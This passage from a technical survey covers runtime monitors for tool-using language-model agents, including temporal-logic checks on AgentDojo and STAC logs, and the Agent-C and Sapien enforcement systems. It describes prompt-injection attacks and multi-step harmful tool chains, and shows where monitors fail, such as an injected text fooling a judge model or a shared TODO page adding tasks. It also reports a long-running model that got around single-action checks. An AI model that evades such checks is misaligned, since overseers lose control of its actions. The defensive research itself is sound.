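Judging every event separately has a different problem, because false alarms accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags each event with probability p, independently of the others, it flags a compliant sequence of n events with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ (*AgentPolicyForge*, 2026). For 15 events and an error rate of 2 per cent, that probability is 26 per cent.

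Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested how well models judge order over long distances. They generated traces of random events and asked the models whether an event A occurred with an event B somewhere after it. Smaller models began to fail when A and B were about 10 steps apart, and did little better than guessing as the gap grew. The strongest models remained accurate over gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they too got worse when the formula was more complex. The models had no tools, so the results do not show how well they would do if they could write a program to search the trace.

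Alamdari and colleagues also compared judges with a method in which a language model only decides which propositions are true at each step, and an LTL monitor uses those labels to check for violations. They tested both on logs of agents delivering packages, cooking and doing science experiments in simulations. Even small models combined with the monitor found violations more reliably than the largest models did as judges. Giving the judges the correct propositions did not reliably help, which suggests that their difficulty was in reasoning about the sequence.

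The comparison favours the monitor somewhat, because Alamdari and colleagues computed the correct answers with the same monitor and perfect labels. The comparison therefore assumes that the formulas express the norms correctly.

The norm from the four traces could work in the same way. A language model would decide whether an action counts as reading, wiping or sending, and an automaton with three states would track the order. But if the model missed a wipe, the automaton would report a violation that never happened.

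## Checking recorded tool calls of language-model agents

Many language-model agents act by calling programs, known as tools, for example to read a mailbox, transfer money or delete a file. Each call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, so a log of calls is close to a sequence of labelled events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed thousands of published logs through a temporal-logic monitor. They ran no agents, and the monitor used only the recorded messages, calls and results.

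Runs that end in the same way can have different logs of tool calls. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking such logs, gives the example of an agent that answers questions about code. In two runs with the same prompt, the agent reached the same correct answer through different calls, so checking only the answer cannot distinguish the runs.

### Two collections of recorded runs

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment for prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in data that the agent will read, such as an email. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing the tasks with the goals within each setting gives 629 test cases. After each run, ordinary program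 code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved the goal. The published logs include both results for about 36,700 runs.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents the second collection, which contains 483 attacks. Each attack is a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless. In one chain, the agent compresses a document into a ZIP archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and then deletes all ZIP files to free up space, which destroys the only remaining copy. Deleting ZIP files is often routine, so the harm depends on the two earlier calls.

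A language model planned the STAC chains, and an automated check ran each call in a simulated environment to make sure it worked. The conversation leading up to the last call is synthetic, so the chains do not show what an agent would have done from start to finish. All the chains are attacks, so STAC cannot show how often a monitor flags harmless runs.

### Temporal logic with data and clock times

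Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) extends LTL with data, the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", and time limits on the temporal operators. For example, it can describe a pattern from the intrusion-detection paper *SoK* (2026), in which a process reads a credential file and opens a network connection within ten minutes.

The rules in this study use the operator ONCE. ONCE φ is true if φ is true now or was true at some earlier position, so it abbreviates "true S φ". ONCE[0,3] φ adds that this was at most three time units ago. Suppose nobody may delete an item unless somebody has approved the deletion of that item within the last three hours:

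G ∀x (delete(x) → ONCE[0,3] approve(x)).

*Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, explains how their monitor, MonPoly, checks a formula of this form. MonPoly keeps a table of approved items with the time of each item's latest approval. At every step it removes entries that are too old, adds new approvals, and reports any deletion of an item that is not in the table.

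| Hour | Event | Table after the update | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(report) | report, 0 | nothing |
| 2 | delete(report) | report, 0 | nothing |
| 3 | delete(photos) | report, 0 | violation: photos |
| 4 | delete(report) | empty | violation: report |

MonPoly can name the item because it evaluates the negated rule, delete(x) ∧ ¬ONCE[0,3] approve(x), and lists every x that makes it true.

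MonPoly can also keep running totals, a task that caused many of the errors made by the small guardrail model that Wen and colleagues trained. In an example from *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017), nobody may withdraw more than $10,000 within 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her total of $12,000. Charlie's withdrawals of $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60 also total more than $10,000, but MonPoly reports nothing because they are 40 days apart.

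### Five rules that require approval

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five generic obligations, each requiring approval before one class of risky action. A program assigns tools to these classes by looking for certain words in the tools' names.

| | Class of action | Words in the tool's name, for example |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | destroying something | delete, cancel, wipe |
| O2 | removing a protection | disable, unlock, bypass |
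| O3 | committing money | transfer, pay, purchase |
| O4 | sending data out | send_email, share, upload |
| O5 | operating or configuring a device or system | set_, execute, install |

A tool counts as an approval if its name contains a word such as "confirm", "approve" or "consent". The formula for O1 is

G ∀a (destructive(a) → ONCE approved(a)),

and the other four have the same form. They are all safety properties. There is no time limit, so an approval never expires.

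The paper works through two STAC chains. Chain 395 has four calls, but the program discards the first two because they only read data. In chain 0, the only event left after this step is an export.

| | Chain 395 | Chain 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant events | approval, then destructive action | export |
| Approval before the risky action? | yes, a call to "confirm_for_deletion" | no |
| Result | the monitor passes the deletion | the monitor flags the export |

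Chain 395 complies with the rule but is one of STAC's attacks, so it counts as a miss in the results. In STAC, the attacker instructs the agent as the user, so a confirmation does not show that the deletion is harmless.

The replay is also more lenient than the formula suggests. Each approval records only its chain number, not the object it concerns, so if a user approves deleting one file, the monitor will pass any later risky action in the same chain, even a money transfer. The formulas for the privacy act had a similar fault, since destroying one file could excuse collecting several.

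### How often the rules fired

The main results for AgentDojo come from runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o without added defences. The attacker succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs.

| Runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful STAC chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

On STAC, MonPoly and three other programs flagged the same 347 chains. One of the three was VeriMon, a monitor whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and another was DejaVu, which uses a different method. A monitoring error is therefore unlikely. However, all four programs received the same classified events, so their agreement does not show that the events were classified correctly.

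Kekatos and colleagues attribute the 136 missed STAC chains to final actions outside the five classes, such as calendar changes and edits to spam rules. This can't be true of all 136, because one of them, chain 395, ends in a deletion, which O1 covers.

The monitor raises false alarms on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs, so it would be hard to use as an automatic block. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a successful attack. At the rates in the table, the monitor would flag about 70 of these and about 2,900 of the 9,900 harmless runs, so only about one flag in 42 would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the five rules to select runs for human review rather than to block calls.

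In 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a rule triggered a warning before the final harmful call, usually only one call earlier. In another 17.7 per cent, the warning came at that call.

The results vary greatly between the four settings:

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
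| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |

The banking monitor catches nearly every successful attack, but it also flags 19 of 24 harmless runs. Both attackers and ordinary users in this setting usually want the agent to send money.

### Why the history made no difference

O1 is a sequence-based specification, but none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so its condition "no earlier approval" is always true. On these logs, O1 therefore gives the same verdicts as an event-based rule that forbids every destructive action, and a simple list of forbidden words would have flagged the same runs.

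In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone until it has finished, so the user cannot approve an action, such as paying a bill, just before the agent takes it. The five rules do not count the original request as an approval, so they flag the agent for paying a bill that the user asked it to pay. One could argue that such a request already approves the payment.

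Each STAC chain has several user messages, so approvals are possible, but only 6 of the 483 chains contain a tool call that counts as an approval. Kekatos and colleagues also searched the users' messages for words that grant permission. A strict search found such words in 39 chains, but they came before the harmful step in only 3.

For comparison, they examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, in which agents handle airline and retail customers and must ask for confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5 per cent of these runs, the user explicitly permits such a change before the agent makes it. Logs can therefore contain the approvals that the rules need. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would detect.

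The study's original list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". The monitor therefore treated calls such as "invite_user_to_slack" as approvals, and each of them switched off all five rules for the rest of the run. Correcting this error during the study raised detection in the Slack setting from 40.3 to 63.9 per cent.

### Payees and recipients

More specific rules can use information that the logs do contain, such as whether the payee was already known. Take two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money, in the same order. In one, the user owes a supplier money, and the agent pays an account that appears in the transaction history. In the other, an email contains an injected instruction, and the agent pays an account mentioned only in that email.

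Kekatos and colleagues replace "approved" with "known payee":

G ∀p (transfer(p) → ONCE known_payee(p)).

A payee counts as known if the account has appeared earlier in the run as the sender or recipient in structured account data. A similar workspace rule requires an email's recipient to have appeared in a contact, participant or sender field. The table compares each new rule with the generic rule for the same kind of action, with the other generic rules switched off, so these figures are not comparable with those for whole settings.

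| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: payment needs approval (O3) | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: payee must be known | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace: sending data needs approval (O4) | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace: recipient must be known | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payee rule misses 53 more of the 576 successful banking attacks than O3 does, but it nearly halves the false alarms. The monitor is 2.9 times as likely to flag a successful attack as a harmless run under the payee rule, compared with 1.8 times under O3. The monitor still flags a legitimate first payment to a new supplier, because that payee is not in the history either.

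With so few harmless runs, the size of the improvement is uncertain, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled the harmless runs of all the models in AgentDojo's published logs. Of 700 banking runs, the payee rule cleared 75 that O3 had flagged and flagged none that O3 had cleared. They report this as highly significant, but the payee rule can only remove flags, so no run could have changed in the other direction. The useful result is that the share of harmless runs flagged fell by about 11 percentage points.

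The gain is also smaller when the other rules are active, because many harmless runs still break one of them. Replacing the generic checks on transfers and emails with the two new rules reduced false alarms across all four settings from 29.0 to 24.2 per cent, and detection from 69.9 to 69.4 per cent.

The same method can distinguish kinds of permission. In a record from R-Judge, a third collection of labelled agent runs, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five generic rules flags this, because the tool's name matches none of the classes. A rule that requires consent for permanent access does flag it, but not when an earlier consent is added to the log.

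### Time windows

The published logs record the order of calls but not when they happened. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote their own short logs, with times in hours, to test rules with time limits.

| Rule | Log | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Data may leave only with a consent from the last 24 hours. | consent at 0, export at 12, export at 48, consent at 50, export at 60 | the export at 48 |
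| A device may act at most twice within 6 hours. | actions at 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40 | the action at 5 |
| A command needs an authorisation from the last 8 hours. | authorisation at 0, command at 6, command at 40, authorisation at 44, command at 48 | the command at 40 |

The three exports are identical events, and each comes after a consent. Only the elapsed time distinguishes the violation from the other two, so a log that recorded just the order of events would not be enough to identify it.

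MonPoly gave the right verdict in all these cases. It also classified all 1,400 artificial runs correctly, but Kekatos and colleagues had generated those runs to match the rules. The tests show that MonPoly applies time limits correctly, but they don't show that such rules would catch real attacks.

### A log format with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every logged event have twelve fields, so that such rules can be tested on recorded attacks. The table groups the fields by purpose and shows what AgentDojo and STAC already provide.

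| Fields | Purpose | In the existing logs |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | when the event happened | missing |
| actor, session_id | who acted, and in which session | no session_id |
| tool, action | which tool the agent called, and for what kind of action | available |
| object, recipient | what the action affected, and who received something | object in about a third of runs; recipient in 39% of AgentDojo runs and 58% of STAC chains |
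| source, trust_domain | where information came from, and how far the monitor may trust it | no trust_domain |
| approval_id | which approval belongs to the action | missing |
| state_before, state_after | what the action changed | missing |

An approval_id would let the monitor match each approval to its action, much as T-NORM matches each payment to an entry into Milan. The approval for deleting one file would then no longer cover a money transfer. The two state fields would allow rules about what an action changed, which may not be clear from its name.

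According to Kekatos and colleagues, the software that runs the agent has all this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little effort. But a field for approvals stays empty if the user never has a chance to approve anything, so they also recommend test environments in which the agent can propose an action and wait for an answer. Even when every field is filled in, a verdict can be wrong if the recorded history is inaccurate.

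### What the replay cannot measure

The study measured only whether a rule fires on a finished log. It did not test what would happen if a monitor stopped the call while the agent was running, when the agent might try something else. It also did not measure how much useful work would be lost, because the flagged harmless runs were never repeated with the monitor in place.

The false-alarm rate has a wide margin of error because there were few harmless runs. With 36 flags in 123 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 22.0 to 37.8 per cent. For the payee rule, with 6 flags in 25 runs, it is 11.5 to 43.4 per cent.

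The classification of tools adds further uncertainty. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tools by hand, and the program agreed with them on 47. Under alternative classifications, the detection rate on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0 to 79.9 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 26.0 to 43.9 per cent. The classifications that detected more attacks also produced more false alarms.

These rules cannot detect some kinds of harm. Many of the 301 unsafe records in R-Judge are unsafe because of what the agent wrote, such as false information or dangerous advice. The generic rules flagged only 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records, along with 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. A monitor would need another method, such as a language model, to judge the text of a message.

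The GPT-4o version in the main AgentDojo results dates from May 2024, and newer agents may behave differently. Across the 22 models for which AgentDojo supplies undefended runs, detection ranged from 48.4 to 91.7 per cent and false alarms from 16.7 to 34.8 per cent. Researchers can produce new logs by running the same tasks on other models, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did with 13 models from six providers. The new logs will have the same gaps unless researchers also change the format and let users approve actions.

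## Stopping a tool call because of what came before it

To prevent a harmful tool call, a system has to run alongside the agent and check each call before it happens, because replaying finished logs cannot stop a call that has already happened. The simplest checks are based mainly on the call itself.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, the trigger might be a money transfer, the condition that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response to ask the user for confirmation. In tests without the rules, an agent controlling a robot carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks in a category, but it carried out none with the rules in place. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

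In one dangerous task, the robot fills a mug with water, finds a laptop and pours the water on it. The last call, "pour", is the same one the robot makes when it waters a houseplant. A rule can still distinguish the two by checking the target object, which an earlier step determined. As with the "has read" flag, the current state happens to contain the part of the history that the rule needs.

Conditions in AgentSpec can access the whole history, but the language has no operators for order, so a programmer who wants to allow one action only after another has to write ordinary code to search the history. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model that had got around checks on single actions, and restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

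### Rules with "before" and "after"

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system whose rules mention order directly. Their main example is a shop's customer-service agent, which must identify the customer before it opens an order. The rule has the form

Before(get_order_details(order), True, find_user_id_by_email(email), condition).

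The agent may call the first tool only if it has already called the second and the condition holds. Here the condition is that the earlier call found a user and that the order exists and belongs to that user. Agent-C looks up the order's owner in the shop's database using functions that the tools' developers supply. "True" means that the rule applies to every call of the first tool, whatever its arguments.

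The language has five basic forms, which designers can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Before | The agent may read a file only if it has opened that file earlier. |
| After | If the agent opens a file, it must close that file later. |
| Seq | The agent must use resource 123 and later dispose of it. |
| Forall | Whenever the agent deletes something, the path must not be "/root". |
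| Exists | The agent must create resource 456 at some point. |

There is no operator for "next", so the language cannot express a rule that two wrong passwords must not directly follow each other.

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C translates the rules and the history, including the proposed call, into logical formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together. If some continuation of the run would satisfy every rule, the call goes ahead. Of the three verdicts for unfinished runs, Agent-C allows the call if the verdict is "satisfied" or "inconclusive" and blocks it only if the verdict is "violated". The table applies the Before and After rules for files.

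| History with the proposed step | Can the run still comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| read | no, because no later event can put an "open" before the "read" | call refused |
| open | yes, if a "close" follows | call permitted |
| open, read | yes, if a "close" follows | call permitted |
| open, read, end of session | no | session ends with an error |

After Agent-C rejects a tool call, the model has to propose something else. If Agent-C has access to the probabilities of the model's next words, it can go back to the start of the rejected call and generate a new one. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide these probabilities, so Agent-C has to send those models the whole prompt again. If several attempts fail, Agent-C records an error message, which the model can read before its next attempt.

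### What the guarantee covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the history complies with the rules and Agent-C accepts a call, the history with that call added also complies. They also prove that every run ending without an error complies.

A run that ends with an error may still violate a norm. If the agent opens a file and then stops, Agent-C can record the missing "close" but cannot make the agent close the file. Schneider's monitors had the same limit.

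The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If two agents serve the same customer at once, one could change an order between the other's check and its call. A slow solver is less of a safety problem, because Agent-C rejects the call if the solver reaches no answer within two minutes. This may block a legitimate action but does not let a violation through.

Rules may refer to a tool's output only if the tool has already returned it. To check a rule that a search must not return another customer's address, Agent-C would have to run the search, and by then the agent would have the address. In the proof, Agent-C changes the history once more after a tool runs, by adding the output. This cannot turn a compliant history into a violation, because no rule about a call refers to that call's own output.

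The solver looks for any continuation that satisfies the rules. If rules could use the outputs of future calls, the solver could assume that a later call returns what a rule requires, although the real tool might never return it. For this reason, only Before rules can use outputs. Designers may not negate a Before rule that uses them, because the negation would require a certain call to happen at some point, possibly in the future.

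### Agent-C on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, using 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They translated the companies' written policies into rules by hand. The table gives percentages for three of the five models they tested. A task counts as completed only if the agent also complied with the policy.

| Setting and model | Complied, without Agent-C | Complied, with Agent-C | Completed, without Agent-C | Completed, with Agent-C |
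|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 100 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

The 100 per cent compliance figures are what the proof predicts. They show that the enforcement works, but not that the rules express everything the companies wanted.

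The increase in completed tasks is harder to interpret. An agent that processes a customer's return without checking their identity fails under this definition, even though the customer got what they asked for. Agent-C makes the same agent do the check first, so the task counts as a success. Some of the increase may therefore come from tasks that the agent would otherwise have finished in breach of the policy.

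Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which a customer asks for something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4 per cent of the retail cases. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request in either setting.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec on the Qwen models, writing the same policies in both languages. With AgentSpec, Qwen3-32B complied in 84.1 per cent of retail tasks and 79.3 per cent of airline tasks. It completed 37.4 per cent of the retail tasks, far fewer than with Agent-C, and 38.7 per cent of the airline tasks, slightly more than with Agent-C. In one adversarial run under AgentSpec, a smaller model identified the customer correctly and then tried to open somebody else's order. AgentSpec conditions can search the history, so better-written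 conditions might have caught this, and the results partly depend on how well Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules.

On ordinary tasks, Qwen3-32B took an average of 333 seconds without any rules, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. For the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, the time for a retail task more than doubled, from 149 to 331 seconds.

### A policy for a single task

A shop can write its rules once because its agent always does the same job, but a general assistant has no fixed job. Sending money is right if the user has asked it to refund the person who paid last week, but theft if the user has asked for a summary of the inbox.

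*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a new policy for every task. Before the agent starts, a language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. Its input includes no emails or web pages, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the policy. During the task, Sapien permits a call only if the history, with that call added, is the beginning of a sequence that the policy allows. The agent may stop at any time, even with the task unfinished, without violating the policy.

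In the paper's running example, the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". The first policy is

get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo).

Policies are regular expressions, like the one for the examination norm. The dot expresses ordering and means "and then", so the agent must fetch the page before it does anything else. Policies can also contain choices, repetitions and steps from two subtasks interleaved in any way.

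The second element is variable binding. "@todo" stores the call and its result under the name "todo" so later conditions can use them. In another of the paper's examples, the agent has to pay an invoice, and the policy compares the proposed amount with the amount in the invoice list the agent has read.

The third element, "defer", leaves a hole in the policy because nobody can know which tools the agent will need until it has read the list. After the agent reads the list, Sapien gives it to the policy-writing model, which writes a second policy to fill the hole. Suppose the list contains two tasks, forwarding an invoice from the company Acme to accounting and emailing Alice a summary of the file notes.md. The second policy lets the agent do the tasks in either order or alternate between them, but in each task it must read before it sends.

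The fourth element is a condition in natural language. Ordinary code can check that the email goes to Alice, but not that it faithfully summarizes notes.md, so Sapien gives a language model the two texts and asks it a yes-or-no question.

Suppose message 9 is the invoice from Acme. Sapien would then decide as follows:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| email Alice | refused | The policy permits only fetching the page. |
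| fetch todo.io/bob | permitted | The policy starts with this call. |
| forward message 9 to accounting | refused | The agent has not read message 9. |
| read message 9 | permitted | The second policy, now in force, allows reading. |
| forward message 9 to accounting | permitted | The agent has read it, and it is an Acme invoice. |
| forward message 9 to accounting again | refused | The policy contains only one forwarding step. |

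The same call appears three times with different results. Agent-C could express the first refusal with a Before rule, but that rule would not cause the second refusal, because one reading allows any number of later forwardings. In a regular expression, each step of the sequence permits one call.

Sapien sometimes cannot determine at first which step a call belongs to. Suppose the agent has to forward an Acme invoice and answer a question from Bob, and must search the inbox before doing each. It searches for "Bob" and then for "Acme". Either search could belong to either task, because the policy doesn't restrict the search words, since an agent could reasonably look for the invoice in many ways. Sapien keeps both interpretations, much as a monitor with missing events keeps several possible states. When the agent forwards the invoice, the message fits only the interpretation in which "Acme"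 was the search for the invoice, so Sapien discards the other.

### Sapien with a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They used the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and the 108 longer tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark with more than 600 tools. Three of the models did only 20 of the Toolathlon tasks because of the cost.

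On AgentDojo, the agents completed one to five fewer tasks with Sapien than without it. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without. On the full set, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate was within 4 per cent of its rate without a policy.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls the agent completely, and asked whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Without a policy, such a sequence always exists. This test gives no compliance rate to compare with Agent-C's. They also tested a simpler policy, a list of permitted tools for each task.

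| Test | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

A list of permitted tools works quite well on AgentDojo, where the attacker often needs a tool that the user's task does not. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools and data that the task requires. A list has to permit those tools, so preventing such an attack depends on checking the call's arguments and what happened before it.

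The delay comes mostly from writing the policies. Checking a call against conditions written in code takes less than a millisecond, but writing the policy takes 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model. The average AgentDojo task takes 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without. On Toolathlon, Sapien raised the average from 548 to 679 seconds (24 per cent). Toolathlon tasks are longer, so the time spent writing policies is spread over more steps. The agent also needed fewer steps with Sapien, perhaps because it could read the policy and use it as a plan.

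### Who writes the sequences, and what they leave out

Agent-C permits any tool call that its rules do not forbid, so the agent can hand out gift cards if nobody has written a rule about them. Sapien instead refuses a call unless its policy allows it, so a gap in the policy blocks legitimate work.

Several AgentDojo tasks failed for this reason. In one, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database contained "London Luxury". Other policies left out a tool that the agent needed for reading. When Sapien refuses a call, it reports which condition failed, and on Toolathlon the agent found a permitted call within one retry in 84 per cent of cases. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals led to a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of these refusals blocked the action the user had asked for, so the agent had no permitted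 alternative.

Stricter policies do not always prevent more legitimate work. When the policy is a list of tools, the model writing it has to permit or forbid email for the whole task, and often forbids it to be safe. With Sapien, the model can permit one email to one address. On Toolathlon, agents completed more tasks with Sapien than with a list of tools.

A shop can have people check its rules before anyone uses them, but nobody reviews a policy that a model has just written for a single request. If the request is vague, the policy will be too. When a user writes "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, Sapien permits a reply to either.

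Language models can also write Agent-C's rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set for the retail tasks, and an agent scored the same with it as with the hand-written set, though the rules may not be equivalent. The hand-written rule for looking up a customer's details requires that same customer to have identified themselves. The generated rule, as printed in the paper, seems to require only that someone has. Kamath and colleagues consider both correct.

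### Conditions that a language model judges

If an attacker can put text into notes.md, that text may cause the judging model to approve a bad summary. The damage is limited because the judge can only add refusals to those made by the conditions written in code. Even if the judge approves every call, the sequence must still satisfy those conditions, but the policy guarantees nothing beyond them. In the example, the agent can send at most one email, and only to Alice, but the email can contain anything.

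Tiffany and colleagues calculated their security figures by counting every judged condition as satisfied. More than 80 per cent of the attacks that Sapien did not rule out depend on the meaning of a text, for example a false statement in a report that the user did request. A working judge might stop some of these, but it can also block legitimate actions. One judge refused to change a rent payment because the user had called it a "standing order" and the bank's records listed it as a single payment.

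Filling a hole in the policy is riskier, because the model adds permitted calls instead of removing them. An attacker who can edit the TODO list can add any task, and the new policy will allow it. Tiffany and colleagues reply that a user who delegates to a page has in effect made the page part of the request. This is reasonable for a private list, but less so for a shared page, since the user may not know who else can edit it.

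Agent-C has no natural-language conditions, but its tests depend on a similar judgement. The airline and retail policies require the customer's consent before certain changes, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool to τ-bench, "action_confirmed", that records consent for a particular action on a particular order. A Before rule then requires this call before, say, a cancellation. But the agent itself calls the tool, so the language model decides whether the customer has agreed. If it misreads "let me think about it" as consent and calls the tool, Agent-C will permit the cancellation, and the run will count as compliant.
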